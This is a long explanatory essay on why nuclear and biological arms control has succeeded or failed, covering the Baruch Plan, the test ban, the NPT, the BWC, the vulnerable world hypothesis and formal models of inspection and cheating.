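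Stalin responded to Hiroshima by starting a crash programme to build a bomb that same month. In the view of historians whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, he feared neither the bomb nor an arms race. He also had reasons to distrust inspectors, who could show an enemy where to strike. His government shifted a little in November 1946, when the foreign minister, Molotov, proposed permanent international inspection under the Security Council and Stalin approved, according to cables described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway. Holloway doubts that either man thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his bomb and knew that Truman wouldn't either.

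In February 1946 Americans learned that Soviet spies had penetrated the atomic programme. Public fear increasingly turned towards the Soviet Union, and support for international control fell. Many people believed that the bomb depended on a single "atomic secret", so they thought that guarding it would keep them safe and that sharing anything would amount to surrender. Scientists explained repeatedly that the basic physics was already public and that the hard part was industrial, but with little effect.

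Zaidi and Dafoe think that several causes would each have been enough to defeat the plan, including the conflict over Europe, Soviet hostility to inspection and the lack of any safe order of steps. Leaders' underestimation of the danger is therefore too simple an explanation for the failure to agree. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better-informed policymaking would have saved the plan. The few changes they think might have saved it include much greater concern about an arms race, but also equal military strength or the death of Stalin in 1945. They also warn against reading too much into a single case.

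### Fallout, Cuba and the test ban

Nuclear testing later became a danger that governments could more easily see as shared, because it did harm in peacetime. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, and the explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as expected. Radioactive ash fell on Marshall Islanders and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. One crew member died that September. Within weeks of the test, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. Scientists traced strontium-90, a radioactive substance in fallout that the body treats like calcium, into milk and then into children's bones. In St Louis, researchers collected thousands of baby teeth to measure it.

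Fallout from nuclear tests in the atmosphere drifted across borders and also fell on the country that set off the bomb. A government that stopped these tests therefore spared its own citizens some harm, even if its rival continued. It also did not have to trust anyone else's account of the danger, because its own scientists could measure strontium in the country's milk.

Even so, nine years passed between the Bikini test and a treaty. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks in 1958 and stopped testing while they negotiated, until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. They disagreed mainly about underground explosions. A test in the air scatters debris that other countries can collect far away, but an underground test sends out a tremor, and scientists using the seismographs of the time could not reliably tell a small explosion from an earthquake. The United States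 therefore wanted the right to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. By early 1963 it was asking for seven visits a year, while the Soviet Union, which regarded inspectors as spies, offered two or three.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed in August 1963, forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It forbids an underground test only if radioactive debris spreads beyond the borders of the state that carries it out. Leaving out other underground tests removed the need for inspectors and did little to weaken the treaty's protection against fallout. It also suited American and Soviet weapons designers, who could continue their work below ground. The treaty addressed the fallout that endangered both countries, but it did not stop their arms race, and they conducted most of their nuclear tests after 1963, nearly all of them underground.

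In October 1962, nine months before the Partial Test Ban Treaty was agreed, the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for thirteen days the two countries were close to war. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, writes that it took the Cuban missile crisis to drive home the threat of nuclear conflict. The timing gives this claim some support. In August 1962 the United States and Britain had proposed a ban that left out underground tests, and the Soviet Union had rejected it. The following July, Khrushchev accepted much the same terms. The fear of fallout was already years old when he refused, so it cannot by itself explain why he changed his mind.

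Other things besides the Cuban missile crisis had changed by the time the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963. Both countries had completed large series of tests in 1962 and had less need of another. The Soviet Union had also fallen out with China, which was working on a bomb and opposed the treaty. Kennedy hoped that a ban would make China's programme harder. China and France refused to sign. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974, and China until 1980.

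The two superpowers were also closer to equal than in 1946, since each could now do terrible damage to the other. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports a similar argument by Boudreaux and colleagues, who think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. The argument applies at least as well to the test ban, because a government that can be destroyed has a stronger reason to treat nuclear war as a common danger than one that has a nuclear monopoly or is trying to break one.

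But the test ban also required far less than the Baruch Plan would have. Nobody had to hand over a mine, admit an inspector or destroy a bomb, so neither side had to make a concession before the other did. The contrast between 1946 and 1963 is therefore poor evidence that greater fear alone produces agreement. Fear may have been enough in 1963 only because the treaty required so little.

### When rivalry outweighs survival

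The political scientist Nathan Sears tried to explain why states so rarely take extraordinary action against threats to humanity. He built on the idea of securitisation from international relations, in which leaders present an issue as a matter of survival and so justify measures that ordinary politics would not allow. In macrosecuritisation, they present it as a matter of survival for all of humanity. Sears completed a dissertation on the failures of macrosecuritisation shortly before he died in 2023.

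Two narratives about a dangerous technology compete among the great powers, according to the abstract of Nathan Sears's dissertation, which appears in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*. One is that the technology threatens humanity, and the other is that a rival threatens the nation. No world authority can decide between them, so the outcome depends on which one prevails among the great powers. Sears names three influences: how stable the distribution of power is, how much domestic influence the people promoting each narrative have, and what leaders believe about the threat. Macrosecuritisation, in which states treat a danger as a threat to all humanity, fails when these influences lead them to fear a rival more than the shared danger.

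All three factors worked against control of the bomb in 1946. The war had overturned the balance of power, Groves had more influence than the scientists, and neither Truman nor Stalin was convinced that the bomb was a greater danger than the other's government. Sears's other two cases are the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention and artificial intelligence since 2014.

In *Nathan Sears* (2023), a tribute to a colleague, Haydn Belfield praises Sears's puzzle of why the great powers came to treat the spread of nuclear weapons and biological weapons as threats to humanity that called for extraordinary action, but not climate change or the existence of nuclear weapons as such. Belfield questions whether the Biological Weapons Convention counts as a success, given the scale of Soviet cheating, and suggests the limits on defences against ballistic missiles as a better example of consensus.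 He also describes the worry that, under this approach, leaders who declare an emergency can use it to justify illegitimate or counterproductive policies.

A harder problem is that the theory can come close to restating what it is meant to explain. Saying that cooperation failed because rivalry prevailed adds little unless someone could have predicted which would prevail. Sears's three influences help, because historians can look for evidence of each from before the outcome. The theory also seems to contrast the two stories too sharply. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, observes that they are often intertwined, since a nation cannot survive the collapse of civilisation. In 1963 Kennedy and Khrushchev were still rivals thinking of their own countries, and they needed only to see that fallout harmed those countries too.

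*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) applies Sears's theory to the history of the bomb and adds two reasons why governments built nuclear weapons and have kept them. When the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity. Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. By the time the danger was widely recognised, armed forces and alliances had come to depend on the weapons, which made them hard to give up.

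The other reason is that nuclear weapons appear to make major wars rarer but the next one far worse. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year. A leader who serves four years faces a risk of about 4% and enjoys whatever peace deterrence brings during that time. Over a century the risk is about 63%, but most of it falls on later generations, and each new leader faces the same tempting trade-off. An earlier article, *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (Rendall, 2022), calls deterrence a "front-loaded good" for this reason. It also reports surveys in which Americans and Russians rated nuclear war as surprisingly likely. Yet people who expect a nuclear war may not consider it a high political priority. Howard Schuman and colleagues found in the 1980s that Americans tended to see it as a worry for the distant future, or one they could do nothing about, while they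 saw unemployment as a current problem.

Calls for radical change have not kept pace with the size of the nuclear danger. Deudney (2024) writes in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* that they were strongest between about 1945 and 1960, and flourished before there were large arsenals or hydrogen bombs. People expected an atomic war soon and thought there was little time to prevent it. As the years passed without one, deterrence came to dominate the debate, even though the number of weapons had grown from a handful to thousands. In the 1980s, new research on how a nuclear war would affect the climate and living things revived the case for abolition. Scientific findings can thus raise perceived risk, but the belief that a catastrophe is close seems to have done more to prompt calls for radical change.

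### Do disasters and near misses bring agreement?

Many people say that governments will control a dangerous technology only after a disaster or a narrow escape. The Cuban crisis is the strongest example, since within a year it led to the hotline between Washington and Moscow as well as the test ban. The explosion of a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986 is another example. Fallout reached Sweden before the Soviet government announced the accident, and by the end of September governments had adopted two conventions, one on giving warning of nuclear accidents and one on helping afterwards. The Montreal Protocol came two years after scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica.

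These examples are easy to remember because an agreement followed. A fair test also has to include disasters and scares that led to no agreement, the largest of which is Hiroshima. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a secret Soviet weapons plant at Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. That November a training tape made American warning computers falsely show a massive Soviet missile attack. Less than two months later, after Soviet troops had entered Afghanistan, President Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II, a treaty limiting nuclear forces. States have also reached agreements without a disaster to prompt them; the convention, for example, was signed in 1972 without a preceding biological catastrophe.

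Weisiger doubts that Cold War false alarms made governments much more open to arms control. His main example is Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that some Soviet officials may have mistaken for preparation for a real attack. A possible objection is that Ronald Reagan later wrote that he was surprised to learn how many Soviet leaders feared an American first strike, and his tone towards Moscow softened in early 1984. But the treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles came only in December 1987, after Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power, and it is hard to say how much the scare contributed to it.

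Secrecy explains part of the difference. In September 1983, Soviet satellites wrongly reported American missile launches, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false. The Soviet government kept the incident secret, and the public heard of it only in the 1990s, so it could hardly have frightened American leaders into negotiating. The Cuban crisis was public and frightened both governments at the same time, and a draft treaty was already under discussion when it ended.

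Leaders can also draw the wrong lesson from a crisis. Weisiger suggests that a serious nuclear scare over Ukraine might convince Russian officials that brinkmanship works and that American uncertainty about their arsenal is worth preserving. A badly frightened government may also hesitate to admit its fear, because a rival that sees how much it wants an agreement can demand concessions on other issues.

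## How does ease of access affect control?

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union could stop most of the world's nuclear fallout because their own tests had caused most of it. They could not have done so if a hundred states had been testing bombs. When more actors have access to a technology, a catastrophe becomes more likely and any one actor's restraint does less to prevent it. But when only a few actors have the technology, they have the most to lose by giving it up.

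### The arithmetic of many hands

Suppose *N* actors hold a dangerous technology, and each independently has a probability *q* of causing a catastrophe with it over some period. The probability that none of them does is (1 − *q*)ᴺ, so the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ.

If one actor gives the technology up, the total risk falls by *q*(1 − *q*)ᴺ⁻¹, the chance that only this actor would have caused a catastrophe. The more actors there are, the more likely it is that another would have caused one anyway. The table shows the results when *q* is 5%.

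| Number of actors | Total risk | Reduction if one actor holds back |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 4.8 percentage points |
| 10 | 40% | 3.2 percentage points |
| 100 | 99% | 0.03 percentage points |

Few agreements include everyone. If *k* of the *N* actors join and keep their word, the remaining risk is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ⁻ᵏ. With 100 actors, the risk falls from 99% to only 92% if half join, to 40% if 90 join, and to 5% if 99 join. The last actor to join lowers the risk by about 160 times as much as the first.

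The number of states with access to a technology affects whether a government should hold back. Suppose a catastrophe would lower each state's payoff by 300, and holding back lowers it by 5. Among ten states, each does better by holding back even if the other nine don't, because this cuts the risk by 3.2 percentage points, a gain of about 9.5. Among a hundred, a state that holds back alone gives up 5 and gains only about 0.09. It should hold back only if at least 78 of the other 99 do. The danger is much greater with a hundred states, but restraint then depends on trusting dozens of other governments.

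Real actors influence one another and pose different levels of risk. One nuclear attack might provoke another, and a few reckless owners may account for most of the risk. If the careful states are also the most willing to sign, a treaty with many members may remove very little of the danger.

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, applied similar reasoning to individuals. Sotos used data from PubMed, a database of medical research, to help estimate the danger from biotechnology, and calculated that civilisation's median survival time would be decades to centuries. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) gives an example in which 180,000 people each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a plague that ends civilisation. Civilisation's median lifespan would then be 3.8 years. If the work were also so expensive that only 2,755 organisations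 could attempt it, the median would be 251 years.

Nobody has measured that one-in-a-million chance, and someone who knows genetics may still be unable to start a plague. Aum Shinrikyo, a well-funded Japanese cult with some trained scientists, tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s without any confirmed casualties. It then turned to nerve gas, which it released on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The calculations are better evidence of how much a barrier such as cost can matter than of how long civilisation will last.

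### Something to guard

A government that wants to restrict access to a technology needs something scarce to control. In *Concluding Observations*, the last chapter of the American Academy's study of dual-use technologies, Harris ranks nuclear technology as the easiest to govern, information technology as the hardest and biology in between. The figures below date from about 2016.

| | Nuclear | Biological | Information |
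|---|---|---|---|
| What a weapon requires | Highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium | A dangerous pathogen or toxin, of which exporters list more than 125 | A computer |
| Where it is found | 15 countries have enrichment or reprocessing plants | Government, university and company laboratories in many countries | Everywhere, with about 15 billion devices online |
| What remains difficult | Producing the material | Turning the agent into a weapon and spreading it | Only the most advanced attacks |

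Harris considers it nearly impossible to govern the development of cyber weapons because they have no chokepoint. Harris also compares 27 kinds of control, from treaties to codes of conduct. Governments, companies or scientific bodies had adopted 22 of them for nuclear technology (one only in part), 25 for biology and 5 for information technology. Biology had the most, but it lacked international oversight of civilian work, which is how other states could learn whether a government was keeping its word.

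These technologies differ in more than ease of access. Harris suggests that governments have made little effort to control cyber weapons partly because no cyberattack had killed anyone. Governments also want to keep using these weapons, since they can often hide their responsibility for an attack. Comparing nuclear with biological weapons better shows the effect of access, because governments have long believed that both could kill on a vast scale.

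### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Natural uranium is less than 1% uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and bomb-makers usually want to enrich it to about 90%. They can also use plutonium, which a reactor produces and a reprocessing plant separates from the spent fuel. Enrichment and reprocessing plants are expensive and hard to equip. Nuclear material also leaves traces that inspectors can detect. Harris notes that work on the other parts of a bomb has no obvious signature. Governments therefore built the system of control around nuclear material.

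At first the superpowers made nuclear technology easier to get. In the 1950s they abandoned secrecy and began sharing the technology with allies such as France and China, according to research by Jeff Colgan and Nicholas Miller described in the Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019). Soon afterwards they worked together to create the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose safeguards are meant to stop states from diverting civilian material to weapons.

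The superpowers soon had reason to regret helping their allies. France tested a bomb in 1960 and left NATO's military command in 1966. China tested one in 1964, after breaking with Moscow. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, trace the superpowers' later cooperation to seeing early on how the bomb could disrupt their alliances.

The United States and the Soviet Union still had to settle a dispute over West Germany. The United States had proposed a NATO nuclear fleet with crews from several countries, including West Germany, and the Soviet Union would not accept a treaty that allowed the fleet. Once the United States dropped the plan, the two governments could agree on a text, and the treaty opened for signature in July 1968.

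The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promise not to help others get the bomb and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire it and to accept IAEA inspections. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear energy, and states with the technology promise to help them use it.

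Some see the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a bargain that benefits both sides, and others see it as a cartel of the strong. Coe and Vaynman argue that it had to be both. In their view, nuclear weapons would have spread widely if the superpowers had not colluded to coerce some states, but the superpowers could do this only because most states complied willingly. Coe and Vaynman support this argument with data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or comply with it.

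In August 1977, for example, the Soviet Union told the United States that it had found what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari Desert. Western governments pressured South Africa, which abandoned the site. The country later built six bombs in secret but dismantled them around 1990.

In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, Verdier models the spread of nuclear weapons as separate prisoner's dilemmas between local rivals, and works out how the superpowers could best combine threats and bribes to contain it. Such a policy is easier to carry out when access is difficult, because fewer states are capable of building a bomb and the superpowers have fewer to threaten or bribe. Building a bomb also takes years, which gives the superpowers time to find out and respond.

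The treaty requires safeguards on exports of nuclear material and specialised equipment, but it doesn't list the equipment. In 1971 a committee of supplier states, chaired by Claude Zangger of Switzerland, began to draw up a list. In 1974 India exploded a device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India had not joined the treaty, so the test did not violate it. Seven supplier governments, including the American and Soviet ones, responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members, now 48 governments, agree on what to sell and on what conditions, although the rules are not legally binding. Harris reports that countries exporting reactors have resisted tighter conditions.

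Enrichment technology has also spread despite suppliers' controls. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the European enrichment company Urenco. He took home designs for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, and the names of firms that supplied the parts. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The network got around the controls partly by using a factory in Malaysia, which was not a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

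In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its weapons programme that December. Stolen knowledge had made a bomb easier to get, but Libya, which had bought a bomb design as well as the parts, was still years from having one.

In March 1963, Kennedy warned that there might be fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975. More than thirty states have explored building nuclear weapons at some point, yet only nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not account for the whole difference, because Kennedy was not making a careful forecast, and many states that could have built a bomb relied on a superpower's protection instead. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, but earlier studies had found otherwise.

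If Coe and Vaynman are right, the treaty's future depends heavily on relations between the great powers. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (January 2026) warns that their growing rivalry is eroding the whole system and that a three-way arms race between the United States, China and Russia could lead to unchecked proliferation.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

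In 1972 states agreed to ban biological weapons outright, partly because they had always been easier to obtain than nuclear ones. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and ordered the American stockpile destroyed. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and its officials doubted that germs, which are slow and unpredictable, would be of much use in war. The biologist Matthew Meselson, who lobbied the White House, argued that it was not in America's interest to pioneer a cheap weapon of mass destruction that weaker states could copy.

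Britain had already proposed dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, which armies valued more. The Soviet Union at first insisted on a single treaty for both but dropped this demand in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, and 189 states now belong to it (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*).

The convention has no inspection system, partly because inspectors would have had little to count. The same germs and fermentation tanks can make a vaccine or a weapon, and a laboratory can destroy a small culture and grow it again later. The convention therefore bans agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, so whether a member is violating it depends largely on what that member intends. The Soviet Union was also unwilling to admit foreign inspectors, and the American government had decided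 that it didn't need biological weapons even if others cheated. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

The Soviet Union expanded its secret programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that employed tens of thousands of people and developed weapons from diseases including plague and smallpox. Western governments suspected the programme existed but did not know its scale until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. If a state could disguise a programme that large as a pharmaceutical industry, inspectors would be much less likely to find one that occupied only a few rooms.

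In the 1990s, members of the Biological Weapons Convention began to negotiate a protocol that would have added inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001. Wasil and colleagues attribute the rejection to concern about proprietary information, and Harris reports that the American biotechnology and pharmaceutical industries opposed on-site inspections. When a technology is in wide civilian use, many companies have something to lose from verification. Fewer companies are in that position in the nuclear industry, which governments dominate.

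The members put verification back on the agenda in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The group operates by consensus, so a single government can block the result. It had not finished its work by December 2025, when Guthrie, who reports on the talks for the website CBW Events, noted that it would reconvene in 2026. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), and in August the United States questioned the phrase "legally-binding" in the passages on verification.

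CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft by the end of that session. None of it binds them until they accept the whole text. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The group has one session left, scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026 according to the UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*.

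If the delegates succeed, the draft will set up one body to advise on science and technology and another to promote international cooperation, but no inspectorate. In August, delegates were still working out what future discussions of verification might cover.

Even without inspectors, the convention has probably done some good, as Trager argues. CBW Events gives it a major part of the credit for the limited spread of biological weapons. The spread may also have been limited because few governments wanted the weapons. If that lack of interest is why the ban has survived easy access, it would not protect against a small group that did want them.

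### If anyone could make a nuclear bomb

The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if Szilard had found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery.

In Bostrom's story, Szilard can't persuade his colleagues to stop publishing unless he tells them why, which would spread the secret. The American government could close every physics department, but some of the expelled students would guess the reason, and scientists abroad would make the discovery themselves. After a few cities were destroyed, governments would have the will to confiscate the materials, but society couldn't do without metal, and broken glass would be everywhere. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live without electricity,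 under constant surveillance, and the authorities execute anyone caught with the materials.

Threats of punishment would not be enough, because a few people would destroy a city even if they died doing it. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would do this, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. He suggests that halving their number might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows in advance how few people it would take to cause a disaster. Similarly, in the many-actor formula with a hundred actors, halving *q* from 5% to 2.5% lowers the total risk only from 99% to 92%.

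How easy a technology can safely be to use depends on how much damage each use does. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device. But if the same team could release a germ that killed billions, Bostrom expects that civilisation would probably end within a few years.

Bostrom concludes that surviving such an invention would require policing good enough to stop almost anyone from preparing an attack. It could also require some form of global governance, since a single state that refused to police its citizens would endanger everyone. To show what such policing might involve, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software scans the recordings for suspicious behaviour. He calculates that at about $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1% of the world's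 output.

He does not say that governments should build it. He accepts that it could help despots put down rebellions, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might be impossible to replace. He leaves open whether any such invention exists. But he doubts that governments could safely wait for one to appear, because a recipe can spread within hours and agreements can take decades.

Bostrom also suggests milder measures, which would create or protect a chokepoint. For example, a few closely monitored companies could print DNA for everyone instead of selling the machines that print it. Scientists could also avoid laser methods of enriching uranium, which might make bomb material cheaper to produce.

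Governments have already accepted a modest version of the duty to police their own citizens. Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council passed two months after Khan's public confession in 2004, requires every UN member to adopt laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. But governments differ widely in how well they enforce it, and in Bostrom's story one lax government could be enough to allow a disaster.

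### When only a few have it

Scarcity can make a technology's holders reluctant to give it up, although Bostrom's story might suggest that the scarcer a technology is, the easier it must be to control. In 1946 the United States was the only country with the bomb, and it would give up its monopoly only as the last step of the Baruch Plan. To see why scarcity can have this effect, suppose that a catastrophe again causes each state a loss of 300 and *q* is 5%, but that the technology brings an advantage worth 20, which its holders share equally.

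| Number of holders | What each would give up | Value to it of the risk it would remove | Better choice if the others keep theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 15 | Keep it |
| 2 | 10 | 14.3 | Give it up |
| 10 | 2 | 9.5 | Give it up |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.09 | Keep it |

In the example, a country that alone holds the technology keeps it because the advantage is so large. If a hundred countries hold it, each keeps it because giving it up alone would achieve so little. The example is too optimistic about control when the number of holders is in between, because it ignores the danger of disarming while a rival stays armed. That danger does not shrink as more countries share the advantage, and it helps explain why none of the five nuclear powers of 1968 gave up its weapons. Harris observes that these countries still regard their nuclear weapons as a military necessity.

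Difficult access helps limit a weapon's spread more than it helps disarmament, because nations that hold a scarce weapon have a selfish reason to enforce a rule that stops others from getting it. No great power could expect to keep biological weapons to itself for long, which may be one reason the Biological Weapons Convention applies the same ban to every member.

States without a technology may resent a rule that exempts those who have it. India considered the Non-Proliferation Treaty discriminatory and refused to sign it. The treaty let India's rival China keep its nuclear weapons. In 2017, after decades of complaints that the nuclear powers were not disarming, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons altogether, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

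Export controls cause similar resentment. At the biological weapons talks in August 2026, some states wanted easier access to materials and expertise for peaceful purposes, while others insisted on their right to refuse transfers. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists this among the most contested issues.

Exceptions for favoured states make the grievance worse. In 2008, the United States persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to let its members sell reactors and fuel to India, which had nuclear weapons and had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other states had given up the right to nuclear weapons in return for that kind of trade.

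## Why do rivals fail to agree even when both would gain?

Two rivals that arm in step often end up poorer and no safer, yet governments seldom agree to stop. According to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, largely without agreed limits. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states.

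Coe and Vaynman regard the main obstacle to arms control as the risk that inspectors may see too much. Someone who checks a military base for banned missiles also learns how the base is laid out and guarded, which would help in an attack on it. They call this the transparency-security trade-off. The usual explanation for failed agreements is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, but they consider this incomplete because a government that wants to prove its honesty can let its rival's inspectors in.

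### How much inspection is enough, and how much is too much

In their model, two states bargain repeatedly over something both want, such as territory. State B can try to develop new arms, and state A can watch it. In each period, A either offers B a share of what is in dispute or takes a costly step to protect itself, such as war, sanctions or its own arms build-up. If A makes an offer, B decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept. If B accepts, it can still secretly spend money on new arms. A always finds out if the attempt succeeds, but may not if it fails.

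If two rivals, A and B, have no agreement, B tries to arm because A will have to offer B more once B has the weapons. A can anticipate this and may attack or start an arms race first. Under an agreement, A gives B a better settlement immediately and B does not arm. If A catches B cheating, A withdraws the better settlement.

Suppose B admits no inspectors, so A has to rely on spies and satellites. Coe and Vaynman prove that an agreement is then possible only if

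δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ(*W* − *V*) − *k*

The left side is what B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. The values in the last column are only illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | What a payoff of 1 in the next period is worth today | 0.9 |
| λ | The chance that one attempt to arm succeeds | 0.1 |
| τ | The chance that A detects a failed attempt | To be found |
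| *k* | What an attempt costs B | 0.1 |
| *W* | What B can expect in future once it has the new arms | 7 |
| *V* | What B can expect in future if the agreement collapses | 3 |
| *S* | What the agreement saves the two states together | 0.5 |

The disputed good is worth 1 per period, so its total future value is 1/(1 − δ), or 10. If the agreement collapses, A can expect 6.5 and B 3, and the conflict destroys the remaining 0.5. This loss, *S*, is the largest reward A can offer B for complying, because A would do better without an agreement if it gave away more.

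Cheating once gives B a 10% chance of moving from 3 to 7 in the next period. That chance is worth 0.36 today, or 0.26 after the cost of trying. B risks losing a reward worth 0.45 today, so it will comply only if the chance of losing it is at least 58%. B always loses the reward if the attempt succeeds, because everyone then knows it cheated. A has to detect at least 53% of failed attempts to bring the overall chance of losing the reward to 58%.

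Less powerful weapons require less monitoring. If the new arms would leave B with 6 instead of 7, A needs to detect only 31% of failed attempts, and if they would leave it with 5, only 9%. Coe and Vaynman therefore think a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons would be easier to monitor than a limit of zero, since a few hidden bombs matter less to a state that already faces a hundred.

Now suppose the new arms are worth 7 to B and A's spies detect only 30% of failed attempts. B has to admit inspectors if it wants an agreement, but what they learn makes an attack by A more promising. With these numbers, an attack is worth 6.5 to A before the inspections. If the inspections raise the value of an attack above about 6.71, no terms can both stop A from attacking and stop B from expelling the inspectors and arming.

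The table compares two cases. In both, B's prospects in a conflict fall by as much as A's improve.

| Gain to A's attack from each extra 10 points of detection | Detection needed to deter cheating | Most detection B can safely allow | Is an agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56% | 72% | Yes |
| 0.10 | 60% | 51% | No |

If inspectors could learn nothing except whether B was complying, an agreement would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat. A neutral inspection agency could come close to this condition by reporting only violations, but both sides would have to trust it to be honest and to keep out spies.

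Coe and Vaynman find similar results when both states can arm and both can inspect. They also assume, more doubtfully, that each government knows everything about the other's situation except whether it is secretly arming. This means A knows how much B would risk by letting inspectors in. The American government misjudged that risk in Iraq's case.

### Iraq, battleships and the Cold War

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to make sure Iraq gave up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear of being overthrown. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to places such as Saddam's palaces and the offices of the agency that guarded him. The palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors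 had good reason to search them. But the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to inspectors would endanger the regime.

American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had something to hide, and in 2003 the United States invaded. Coe and Vaynman argue that without the trade-off Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspections, and there would have been no war. That claim may be too strong, because a 1998 law made it American policy to support Saddam's removal. He therefore had little reason to expect a reward for complying, even if the inspections had been harmless.

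Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the London Naval Treaty of 1930 hardly needed inspectors, because spies and newspapers would report a new battleship long before it was ready to fight. The British Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or measuring their guns. Spies could not detect a ship that was slightly too heavy, and Italy and Japan built cruisers over the 10,000-ton limit. But the Admiralty expected to notice any large excess.

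Aircraft and armies were harder to limit because a factory that made airliners could soon switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. Inspections could have dealt with this. Allied inspectors had checked German factories and forces after 1919, and both Britain and France thought the system had worked. France wanted inspections in any wider agreement, but Britain refused, partly because they would have revealed how small its stocks of war material had become. Britain had promised under the Locarno treaty of 1925 to defend France against a German attack, and ministers feared France would see that the promise was worth little. The United States worried that inspections would let Japan learn about American defences in the Philippines.

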